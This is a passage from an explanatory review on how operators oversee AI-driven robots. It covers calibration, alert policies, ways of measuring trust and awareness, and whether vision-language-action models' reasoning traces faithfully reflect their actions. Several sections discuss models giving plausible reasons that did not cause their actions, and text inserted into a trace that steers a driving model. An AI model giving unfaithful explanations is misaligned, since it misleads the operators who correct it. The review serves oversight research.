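| C | 95% at all 100 | 75 of 100 |

Robots A and B are both calibrated, but only A shows the operator which junctions to check. Robot C is overconfident. With the 80% threshold from earlier, robot C's operator would never stop it, while robot A's operator would stop robot A at 50 junctions.

Neural networks often behave like robot C. A network that chooses between options usually gives each one a raw score z, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to one:

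pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The softmax formula converts a network's scores of 3 for right and 1 for left into 88% and 12%, but it does not ensure that the robot is correct 88% of the time. Engineers can correct this by comparing the network's confidence with its results on examples it did not train on. If it was correct in only 70% of the cases where it gave 88%, the display should show 70%. Bansal and colleagues made this kind of correction for the review tasks, but Cohen and colleagues made none, so their "probabilities" were not reliable estimates of success.

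Correcting the average doesn't remove confident mistakes. If robot A's stated 90% is accurate, it is still wrong at five of those 50 junctions, and the operator can't tell from the display which five. An inaccurate figure can also distort the operator's own confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high, while the type of explanation made no difference. People may also dislike it when an AI admits doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedged messages were among those that led to the best decisions, but the interactions felt less smooth.

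Software can also use the AI's confidence to decide when to involve a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accuracy on the picture puzzles would have changed if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were more than ten percentage points apart, and otherwise used the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The gain would have come from accepting more of the AI's right answers, since recovery from its wrong ones would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%.

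### Robots that learn when to ask for help

Operators can't use a figure on a screen if they are looking elsewhere. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that decides at each moment whether an exploring robot should carry on or alert its operator. The policy uses the robot's recent movement, the area it has explored and a map of nearby obstacles. Ideally, it sends an alert only if the robot is unlikely to make progress alone and a person is likely to help.

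The policy learned from recordings of 134 simulated missions. Ordinary progress earns one point. An alert earns between 6 and 11 points if the operator steps in and the robot then explores new ground. It loses a point if the help achieves nothing, or if nobody responds and the robot makes progress anyway. The network also learns to predict how well the robot will do alone and how much the operator's help will achieve. In simulation, these predictions made the alerts more effective.

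Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors. Each completed three 10-minute missions while also checking images of objects the robot had detected. One mission had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule triggered an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
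|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per mission | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to successful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy was significantly better on the first four measures. Trust and ratings of the alerts' usefulness did not differ significantly. Recovery after an alert took 11 seconds instead of 14, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.056).

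This study is the best evidence here for the sceptics' approach, because it used a physical robot and operators who had other work to do. But it did not compare alerts with explanations. The policy also looks for robots that are stuck or making slow progress, so it would be unlikely to send an alert about a search robot that drives quickly into the wrong corridor, since that robot is still exploring new ground.

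### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes keeping the reasons but dropping the recommendation. He compares two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and points out the evidence for and against it. Miller's "evaluative AI" works like Prudence. In his example, a doctor examining a skin lesion sees a few likely diagnoses and can look up the evidence for and against each.

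Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put this into practice with the weight of evidence, which measures how much an observation x supports a hypothesis h:

weight = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose a thermal camera shows a warm patch in 60% of corridors where someone is trapped and 20% of those where nobody is. The patch then has a weight of log(60/20), or about +1.1. Evidence against the hypothesis that someone is trapped has a negative weight.

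| Hypothesis | Thermal camera | Microphone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is on the right | Warm patch, +1.1 | No voice, −0.6 | +0.5 |
| Someone is on the left | No warm patch, −0.7 | Faint voice, +1.6 | +0.9 |

The total favours the left, but an operator who knows that a colleague left a radio playing there can ignore the voice, which cuts the left total to −0.7. An operator who was told to go left because of the voice would not have seen the case for going right.

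Le and colleagues tested the approach by asking people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. People who saw the evidence for all three options made better decisions than those who saw a recommendation and the evidence for it. They also relied less on wrong predictions, although they rejected slightly more correct ones.

In a later, less favourable test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether sets of words contained a particular theme. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who received one, and took 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9. Recommendations did lead people to accept a theme on less evidence, which Benk and Miller consider a hidden bias that could weaken human oversight. However, people working without AI were very cautious about accepting themes,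 so requiring less evidence was not necessarily worse.

Miller intends his approach for important, infrequent decisions where people have time to explore, and he expects it to demand more mental effort. It would suit a commander planning which wing to search next better than an operator with a few seconds at the junction.

### New buildings and corrections

Defenders of explanations can reply that past results are a poor guide to a new situation. Suppose the search robot chose well at 180 of 200 junctions (90%) in drills. If it was right at 178 of 190 junctions in offices but only two of ten in warehouses, an operator at a warehouse fire who trusted the 90% would let the robot proceed when they should stop it. Separate figures for each kind of building would help, but they would rest on fewer trials. A robot that succeeds in four of five attempts could plausibly have a true success rate from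 about 30% to 99%. There may be no figures for a partly collapsed building.

Confidence has the same weakness, because engineers calibrate it on conditions they have already recorded. Nineteen of Sheidlower and colleagues' participants recognized this problem with past results, mentioning that a record on another task was useful only if the tasks were similar. One participant would otherwise ignore it and "just use my gut". The researchers matched similar tasks by hand after finding automatic methods less consistent.

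An operator also can't tell from a reliability figure how to correct the robot. The robot's confidence could be 55% because smoke has covered the lens, because both corridors look equally promising or because it has mistaken a radiator for a person. The operator should switch sensors in the first case, let the robot choose in the second and send it left in the third. Jiang and colleagues' participants had to work out what was wrong mainly by watching what the robot did, such as stopping or going back over the same ground.

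Reasons can sometimes reveal a failure before it appears in any record, as Silva and colleagues' wildfire tree did for a change in the wind. A written reason from a language model would give such a warning only if it accurately described the policy.

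## How operators' judgements are used to score explanations

Supporters and critics of explanations both cite experiments in which people make judgements, and the conclusion can depend on which judgement the researchers score. In the RoboLeader experiment, for example, the researchers would have favoured a display that led to more mistakes if they had used only trust ratings.

### Ratings of satisfaction, trust and teamwork

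The easiest method is to ask people afterwards what they thought. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), which is typical of current practice, had participants use a five-point scale after each run to rate 14 statements about trust in the robot and seven about its explanations, such as how detailed, complete and useful they were.

Such ratings measure operators' opinions, which matter because an operator who finds the messages irritating may switch them off. But operators can't take into account information they don't have. For example, an operator may give a message about a warm patch the top score for completeness because nothing on the screen shows that the robot also detected rubble.

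Many robot studies use broader questionnaires. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) introduced a set now known as the Godspeed scale in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*. They had in mind service and entertainment robots, whose success depends on satisfying users. People rate the robot on 24 five-point scales, each running between two opposite words, such as "machinelike" and "humanlike" or "foolish" and "sensible". The answers give separate scores for human likeness, liveliness, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety.

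None of the 24 pairs measures whether the person understands the robot. The safety items cover feelings such as "anxious" or "relaxed", so an operator who stays calm while the robot drives onto a weak floor would give it a high safety score. One pair, "artificial" and "lifelike", counts towards both human likeness and liveliness, so those two scores will tend to rise together.

Researchers often defend a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when people answer related questions consistently. For the Godspeed questionnaire's measures of human likeness and liveliness, Bartneck and colleagues report values from 0.70 to 0.93, against a recommended minimum of 0.7. But alpha can be high even when the questions measure the wrong thing, for example if a pleasant voice improves every answer although nobody has understood the robot. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale*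 (2024), which checks how the questionnaire was developed, rates Godspeed at 23%. It records no test of validity, which is whether the questions measure what they are supposed to. Bartneck and colleagues warn that people answer after the event and may give socially acceptable answers. They consider observing behaviour much more reliable.

Teamwork questionnaires have similar limits. They often measure fluency, which is how well partners coordinate the timing of their actions, usually with few words. The eight statements in the HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) include "the human-robot team worked fluently together" and "the robot was uncooperative". According to the database, which rates the scale at 46%, the scale's developer reported a test of validity. A firefighter might still call the search robot fluent because it never gets in the way, even if it skips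 a room. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*, therefore uses objective measures alongside the ratings and links the two in a user study.

Trust questionnaires don't all measure the same kind of trust. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) used one in which people estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and another that includes the statement "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". Operators could rate a robot as reliable because it always chose the right corridor, yet feel uneasy because it moved jerkily.

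The percentage is useful because researchers can compare it with the robot's record. If the robot chose well at 80% of junctions, an operator who answers 95% trusts it too much and one who answers 60% trusts it too little. The assistive-robot study adapted the same questionnaire to a five-point scale, so its answers can't be checked this way. Of the studies covered by *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% used their own questions and 20.6% used validated tools, which makes trust scores hard to compare across studies.

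### Asking what the operator knows

Researchers can test what operators know instead of asking for their opinions. The best-known test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Experimenters freeze a simulated mission at an unpredictable moment, blank the screen and ask the operator questions with known answers. At the junction, they might ask where the robot is (perception), which corridor it has left unsearched (comprehension) and where it will be in 40 seconds (projection). The operator's score is the share of correct answers.

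*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) used SAGAT in a mock search-and-rescue task. Thirty people walked between stations in a cluttered room while a four-legged robot scouted ahead. Some saw the robot's position and planned path through augmented-reality glasses and others on a phone. The questions covered the robot's location, heading and next target, as well as hazards such as a remote-control car.

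The glasses made people better at perceiving the robot, but not at understanding or predicting what it was doing. They also did not make people more aware of their surroundings. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people no longer had to look at a map, but looked at the virtual markings instead of the room.

*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) gives one point for each correct answer about perception, comprehension or projection, up to 30 per trial. Adding the points together can hide which level an operator struggles with. An operator who always knew where the vehicles were and what they were doing, but never where they would go next, would score 20, the same as one who got two out of three answers right at every level.

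*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, supports scoring the levels separately. SAGAT detected a difference that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies. It did so in 94% of the 64 studies that froze the task, analysed the answers by level or by question, and had enough participants. This is good evidence that SAGAT responds to changes in awareness. However, Endsley also wrote the main comparison of SAGAT with its closest rival, so more independent evidence would be welcome. There is less evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results, and reviewers disagree about whether the freezes disturb the task.

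SAGAT scores can be misleading when the display contains the answers. If the tablet shows "far end in 40 seconds" and the experimenter asks when the robot will get there, a correct answer shows only that the operator read the screen. A better question, such as whether the robot will be back before the firefighter reaches the stairs, would require the operator to combine facts. Even a perfect SAGAT score would not show that the robot's stated reason was true.

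Experimenters cannot pause a real fire to question operators. They can instead ask questions while the task continues, as in the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), but SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, and it harmed performance or affected workload in six of 15 studies. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) argues that robots in real use will have to assess people's awareness passively, preferably without making them wear eye trackers or other sensors.

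The usual alternative is to let people rate their own awareness. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they answer ten questions on a scale from 1 to 7 after the task. The score is

SART = U − (D − S)

where U is how well they feel they understood the situation, D is how much attention it demanded, and S is how much attention they had to give.

Suppose one operator notices that the left corridor is unsearched, the radio is fading and a firefighter is heading the wrong way. This operator finds the situation demanding and gives ratings that total U = 15, D = 18 and S = 16, for a score of 13. A second operator notices none of this, has a quiet mission and gives ratings that total U = 16, D = 8 and S = 20. This less aware operator scores 28, more than twice as high as the first.

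The evidence suggests that operators' ratings of their own situation awareness can be inaccurate in practice. Most of the studies covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no significant correlation between SART, a self-rating scale, and tests such as SAGAT. SART scores correlated with workload instead, and self-rated awareness correlated with confidence. People may also rate their awareness highly because they succeeded at the task.

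*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) used both SAGAT and SART. Its 31 participants guided 20 simulated robots towards a target while marking hazards to avoid. Participants with higher SAGAT scores tended to bring the robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 with the remaining distance), while SART scores had no significant correlation with performance. Wattearachchi and colleagues concentrated on the participants' second attempts partly because these produced more significant correlations, which probably makes the link between SAGAT scores and performance look stronger than it is. They also report a correlation of −0.51 between SAGAT and SART and interpret it as agreement. Since higher scores mean more awareness on both measures, a negative correlation would mean that participants with higher measured awareness tended to rate their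 own awareness lower.

### Predicting the robot's next action

An operator who understands a robot should be able to predict what it will do. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should score explanations by what people can do with them. They agree that participants' opinions are worth collecting, but note that answers may depend on who the participants are and how researchers word the questions. They propose five measures for people checking or debugging an agent.

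| Measure | Example at the junction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Will it turn left or right? | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about a long task |
| Identifying the overall goal | Is it looking for people or mapping the building? | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Predicting the next sub-goal | Will it finish this wing before going upstairs? | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
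| Finding a change that would alter the action | Would it go left if the floor were clear? | The smallest such change takes a lot of computing to verify |
| Time taken to answer | How long did the operator need? | Very noisy |

The proposed measures for people working with an agent are the team's score, the time the team takes, and how often the partners get in each other's way. A drawback of the team's score is that people can do well without using the explanation.

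Researchers have used next-action prediction most often, because the policy supplies the correct answer. Its results need a baseline, because if the search robot turns right at 70% of junctions, someone who always answers "right" will score 70% without understanding the robot. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that sees no explanation. In Anderson and colleagues' study, such a group did best at predicting some decisions by guessing that the agent would attack the weakest enemy.

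An average can also hide poor accuracy on the predictions that matter most. Suppose the robot makes a sensible choice at 80 of 100 junctions and a mistake at the other 20. A person who always predicts the sensible choice will be right 80% of the time but foresee none of the mistakes. An operator needs to foresee mistakes to prevent them, so researchers should score those 20 junctions separately.

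The test also restricts what the explanation can contain. "Turning right, far end in 40 seconds" may be the most useful message for the operator, but it contains the answer to "Left or right?" Researchers have to leave the action out of the explanation or ask about a later action. As with Hayes and Shah's answers, a correct prediction also doesn't show that the person knows the robot's reason.

### Finding the goal or the fault

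A robot may take hundreds of actions to reach a goal, so people can understand single actions without understanding the goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible.

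The 100 participants saw a game scene with an explanation, chose the agent's goal from the four options and stated their confidence. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. In the table, "confident" combines the answers "confident" and "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
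|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the agent almost as well from a sentence about its next action as from a video, but their answers were correct about half as often. Of the 48 "very confident" answers based on the sentence, 21% were correct, slightly worse than guessing. Confidence predicted accuracy better with the videos, where 60% of "very confident" answers were correct. A questionnaire about understanding would have shown little of the difference between the sentence and the video.

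The accuracy scores also need careful interpretation. The reward charts did better than chance mainly because of the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified correctly 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign. People who saw sentences identified the surviving agent correctly 46.5% of the time, but they also chose "survive" more often than any other goal. They may have assumed that an agent would want to stay alive. Someone who always chose "survive" would score 100% for that agent and 0% for the others.

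The study also had no group without explanations, although the sentence explanation is close to the plain description that Gyevnar and Towers suggest as a baseline. The study asked only four questions per explanation. Several participants found the task or the explanations confusing, so the low scores may partly reflect poor instructions. Response time was a weak guide to understanding, because correct and incorrect answers took similar times for every explanation except the sentence, where correct answers took longer.

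For the search robot, goal identification suits an inspector who suspects that training rewarded the wrong thing. A robot rewarded for covering floor area might appear to be searching for people until it drives past a casualty. But the experiment is easier than the inspector's job, because the inspector would not have a list of four goals with one correct answer.

Finding a fault is closer to an operator's everyday work than rating an explanation is. In the RONAR study in Walker's dissertation, the researchers compared participants' accounts of each failure with labels written by experts. For example, the experts labelled one failure as a cup hitting a chair and falling out of the gripper at 1 minute 8 seconds. In a separate part of the study, RONAR's narrations received an average overall rating of 4.50 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for those of a language model given the raw data. Those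 ratings alone do not show whether the narrations helped anyone find the fault.

### Accepting, overriding or taking over

An operator who has worked out the robot's goal may still let it make a bad turn. Tests of reliance score the operator's decision by recording whether operators accept the robot's right choices and override its wrong ones. The percentage of correct judgements can hide a serious loss, even though it seems the natural summary.

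Suppose an operator judges 100 of the search robot's decisions without explanations and another 100 with them. In each set, 80 decisions are right and 20 are wrong.

| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong decisions accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 17 |
| Wrong decisions caught, out of 20 | 12 | 3 |
| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 72 | 79 |
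| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.93 | 0.61 |

The operator makes seven more correct judgements with explanations than without them. The improvement comes entirely from accepting more of the robot's decisions, most of which are right. The operator now misses 17 of the 20 errors. An operator who accepted every decision would make 80 correct judgements, one more than the operator with explanations, but would catch none of the errors.

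Sensitivity, or d-prime, measures how well someone separates right decisions from wrong ones, as distinct from how willing they are to accept either:

d′ = z(share of right decisions accepted) − z(share of wrong decisions accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive, and smaller ones become negative. Without explanations, the operator accepts 75% of right decisions and 40% of wrong ones, so d′ = 0.67 − (−0.25), or about 0.93. With explanations, the shares are 95% and 85%, so d′ = 1.64 − 1.04, or about 0.61. (Both results are calculated from unrounded z values.) An operator who accepted right and wrong decisions equally often would have a d′ of 0.

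The lower d′ suggests that the explanations persuaded the operator without helping them tell good decisions from bad. But 20 wrong decisions are too few to measure d′ precisely, and a difference of 0.32 could easily be due to chance. The fall in errors caught from 12 to three is much harder to attribute to chance, so the clearest finding would be that the operator had become more willing to accept decisions, right or wrong. The formula also assumes that the operator's impressions of right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true.

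Whether the change matters depends on how serious each mistake is. As before, suppose a missed error wastes 60 seconds and a needless stop wastes 15. The operator without explanations then wastes 8 × 60 + 20 × 15 = 780 seconds. The operator with explanations wastes 17 × 60 + 4 × 15 = 1,080 seconds, despite making more correct judgements. If both mistakes wasted the same amount of time, the explanations would save time. Researchers should therefore report separately how often people accept right decisions and how often they accept wrong ones, so that a fire brigade can weigh the two mistakes for itself.

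These numbers also depend on how often the robot is wrong. Experimenters often include many errors so that they have enough to analyse. Participants who saw the search robot err at one junction in five would probably be more alert than a real operator whose robot erred at only one in 100.

Scoring is harder when the robot is moving, because researchers can't tell whether an operator who does nothing agrees, is hesitating or is watching another screen. Timing also matters, since stopping a robot at the junction where it takes a wrong turn saves much more time than stopping it at the far end of the corridor. A fair score for takeovers would include the delay and what happened afterwards, because an operator can be right to take over and then steer the robot somewhere worse. Menkes and colleagues avoided these problems by using paused scenes, but could not measure timing.

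### Agreeing with an expert

Researchers can also ask an experienced operator why the robot should have made each decision, such as turning right, then count how often the robot's stated reason matches the operator's. This seems a stricter test than asking novices whether they are satisfied, since an experienced operator will notice a reason that makes no sense in a burning building. But a match shows only that the explanation is plausible, because the operator doesn't know what happened inside the robot's network.

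Suppose the expert would turn right because of a warm patch.

| What the policy responded to | Reason the robot gives | Matches the expert | Faithful to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm patch | Warm patch | Yes | Yes |
| Width of the corridor | Warm patch | Yes | No |
| Width of the corridor | Width of the corridor | No | Yes |
| Width of the corridor | Low battery | No | No |

Scoring by agreement gives full marks to a robot that responded to the width but reported heat, and none to a robot that truthfully reported the width. If engineers used this score to choose between explanation methods, they would favour the one that invents sensible reasons. A language model is well suited to inventing them because it has learned from many examples of people giving sensible reasons.

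The truthful answer about width might be the most valuable one the operator could get. It could reveal that the policy had learned to rely on width because casualties in its training buildings happened to be in wide corridors, and that it would fail in a building with narrow ones. The policy could also have a good reason that no expert would think of. For example, it might have learned that a certain echo, which firefighters can't hear through their masks, means there is an open door further along. An expert would probably reject "because of the echo", although it was both true and useful. When experts disagree with an explanation, engineers should therefore investigate the policy rather than only mark the explanation wrong.

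Researchers also need a baseline for agreement. If the expert cites heat at 80 of 100 junctions, a program that displays "warm patch" every time will agree 80% of the time without any information about the robot. Researchers would need to look at the other 20 junctions and check how often two experts agree with each other. They would also need a rule for partial matches. Walker notes that a robot's failed attempt to pick up an object may involve several problems at once, such as a badly chosen grip and an object that changes shape. If an expert names both and the robot's explanation includes only one, the researchers must decide whether that counts as agreement.

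Expert labels are more trustworthy when they describe events. In Walker's recordings, experts could see the cup hit the chair. Another label was that the robot had detected a white shirt but classified it as clean. Experts could establish this because the robot's software classified clothes in a separate step. If a network has no such steps, engineers would have to test the policy itself to find out whether the robot turned right because of the warm patch. For instance, they could remove the patch in a simulator and see whether the robot still turned right.

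## Whether explanations are true of the policy

Suppose the tablet shows "Turning right because of a warm patch", but the network turned because the right corridor is wide. Defenders of added layers can accept this. They argue that if warm corridors were mostly wide in training, an operator who believes the message will usually predict the next turn correctly, and a busy person needs only a useful approximation. Critics reply that a false reason is worse than none, because people act on reasons. An operator who knows that the patch is only a radiator will call the robot back, although heat had nothing to do with its choice. At a fire with warm, narrow corridors, the operator will wrongly expect the robot to search them.

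Rudin proposes replacing the network with a policy people can read. Anyone who keeps the network has to find out whether the cause given in an explanation produced the action.

### Changing the supposed cause

People's approval of an explanation doesn't show that it is true of the policy, because they can't see inside the network. Even correct predictions of the robot's behavior don't show this when two possible causes occur together. Engineers can separate the causes in a simulator by building corridors, unlike those in the robot's training, where one cause appears without the other.

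| Right corridor | A robot that follows heat | A robot that follows width |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and wide | Turns right | Turns right |
| Warm and narrow | Turns right | Turns left |
| Cool and wide | Turns left | Turns right |
| Cool and narrow | Turns left | Turns left |

If every warm corridor in the recordings is wide and every cool one is narrow, a robot that chooses its turns by heat and one that chooses by width will behave identically. Their behavior differs only in corridors that are warm and narrow or cool and wide. If the robot turns left at a warm, narrow corridor, its message about heat was false, however sensible it seemed.

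In an intervention, researchers change one supposed cause of an action, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the action changes as the explanation implies. If the robot writes a reasoning trace before it moves, they can also edit the trace.

These tests don't always give a clear result. If a warm patch and a voice both point to the right, the robot may still turn right when the patch is removed, even though it used both. An edited image or sentence may also disturb the network only because it is unfamiliar. Good experiments therefore include controls, such as putting the policy's own text back unchanged or replacing it with nonsense.

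### Text that fits the action

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that selects the action. Reasoning can improve performance without reflecting that process.

They studied driving, and treat the path from observation to action as a chain. The model receives an observation o, writes a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a decision z₃, such as "turn right", and then plans a path a. In a fully faithful policy, each link depends only on the one before it:

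P(a, z | o) = P(z₁ | o) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(z₃ | z₂) × P(a | z₃)

The formula doesn't allow the camera image to affect the action directly, as it does in an ordinary VLA, so overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" would have to make the car turn right. This standard is very strict, because a robot's stated reason for turning could be true even if the robot also needs its camera for details that "turn right" doesn't specify, such as how to steer around rubble.

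Intervening on every trace during training is impractical, so Foutter and colleagues check five pairs of links for consistency instead.

| Links compared | Question at the junction |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | Is there a warm patch on the right? |
| Scene description and justification | Does the patch justify searching the right side first? |
| Justification and decision | Does "search the warmer side" lead to "turn right"? |
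| Decision and path | Does the planned path turn right? |
| Justification and path | Does the path lead to the warmer side? |

Consistency is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be true of the policy. A policy that fitted the formula would pass all five checks, but a network that turned because of the corridor's width could also pass them if it generated a consistent explanation about heat.

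The project began with a study of whether better driving brings better reasoning. An annotator compared reasoning traces from two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving VLA, on 200 samples. One version was trained only on demonstrations, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning. The annotator judged whether the two traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The car's sideways position improved most reliably when reinforcement learning had also improved the trace. But it also improved in some cases where both traces fitted the scene equally badly, and in some where the version trained only on demonstrations had the better trace. Planning can therefore improve while the reasoning stays the same or gets worse. The 200 samples were split into six categories, which leaves too few in each to estimate how often this happens.

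Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies, using 40,000 traces labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rewarded a driving model for accurate paths and for traces that the critic rated as consistent. The table shows results on about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, after training on American data.

| What training rewarded | Passed all five checks | Average path error |
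|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no reward | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Accurate paths and consistency | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Training for consistency lowered accuracy by about 4% compared with training for accuracy alone, and almost four in ten traces still failed at least one check. Gemini also graded these final traces, so the model may partly have learned to produce traces that Gemini passes. In a separate comparison, however, Gemini's grades matched the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check.

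The last test used software to add a hazard, such as a falling cyclist or a fire, to images of 66 road scenes. In about five scenes (7.6%), the consistency-trained model responded properly in both its text and its path, compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper presents this difference of about two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement. The test didn't change the trace, so it can't show whether the model's path depends on what it writes.

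Checking whether a model's text agrees with its driving can even favour a model that responds to the text but not to its meaning. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared three driving models in a simulator. For one of them, ORION, text and driving agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. The researchers then took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it throughout another run. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds at 81.9% of steps. The same words in random order did so at 81.4% of steps, and repeating the single word "depicts" did so at 90.4%, with nearly twice the effect.

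Alpamayo 1.5 looked less consistent, with agreement as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car. One reason was that it kept generating instructions to brake after its own car had slowed to a crawl. But the meaning of the text did affect its planned path. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened the path, and instructions to accelerate lengthened it. When the text described a non-existent car at every step, Alpamayo had travelled 20 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds. Reinserting its own text didn't change the planned path, so the editing procedure itself didn't cause these effects. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because Alpamayo had not trained on simulator images and may have relied more on the text.

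### When the text moves the robot

The main evidence that a reasoning trace can affect a robot arm's movements comes from *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* by Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026). They tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes a short text about the scene and its next step before every ten movements. They used LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten simulated tasks that all take place in one scene, so only language identifies which task the robot should do.

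With correct instructions, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of episodes. Swapping the objects in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", cut success to 11.5%. Keeping the wrong instruction but replacing the robot's trace with the one it writes when the instruction is correct raised success to 59.3%. All ten tasks improved, by between 10 and 87 percentage points. A trace that only restated what the camera showed could not have had this effect.

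The repair still left success 38 points below normal, although Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15. They didn't try an empty trace, so some of the gain may have come from removing the wrong text. They tested one model on ten simulated tasks, which they chose because language matters most there. They do cite an earlier experiment with a different policy, in which corrections based on human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

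Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) later tested DeepThinkVLA in *When Reasoning Helps Action* and found a much smaller effect. Their software detects when a trace is going wrong and steers the model towards a correct one as it writes. This raised the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but success over 1,509 simulated episodes barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. In another 100 episodes, they replaced the text outright.

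| Text the robot acted on | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| A correct account | 89% |
| Its own, with the stated action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences was significant. When the robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, its gripper moved accordingly 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and hardly moved in the remaining cases. Some of those remaining cases may be harmless, since a robot can state that it will grasp a cup while its arm is still moving toward it.

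The instructions in this study were correct, so the robot could work out its goal without the trace. In the repair experiment, the trace was the only input that contained the right goal. A trace may therefore matter most when it gives the policy information it can't get elsewhere. "The right side is warmer" adds no such information, because the search robot's thermal camera already shows it.

The effect also depends on the model. When Karnik and colleagues steered Alpamayo 1.5's text in the same way, its collision rate on 300 difficult driving clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. This is consistent with how the model responded to inserted text in the other simulator.

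Training may explain why some models make so little use of their text. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning. A language model had written the example reasoning after seeing where the human driver went. Leaving out the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the car's speed, past positions and route lowered them sharply. One model that received no images and wrote no reasoning planned at least as well as a model with both. Because the models were trained separately, the comparison shows that good planning didn't require the reasoning, but not that a given model ignores what it writes.

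An operator might ask a robot, "Would you have gone left if the floor were clear?" to learn its reasons. A correct answer could still be a poor guide to the robot's behaviour. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about what influences a car in a given scene, and also had them plan paths for altered versions of the scene. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at adjusting their paths. Most models either overreacted to the change or kept to their original path. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but Chembu and colleagues are right that a fluent rationale is no evidence of causal understanding.

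### What the network does with the instruction

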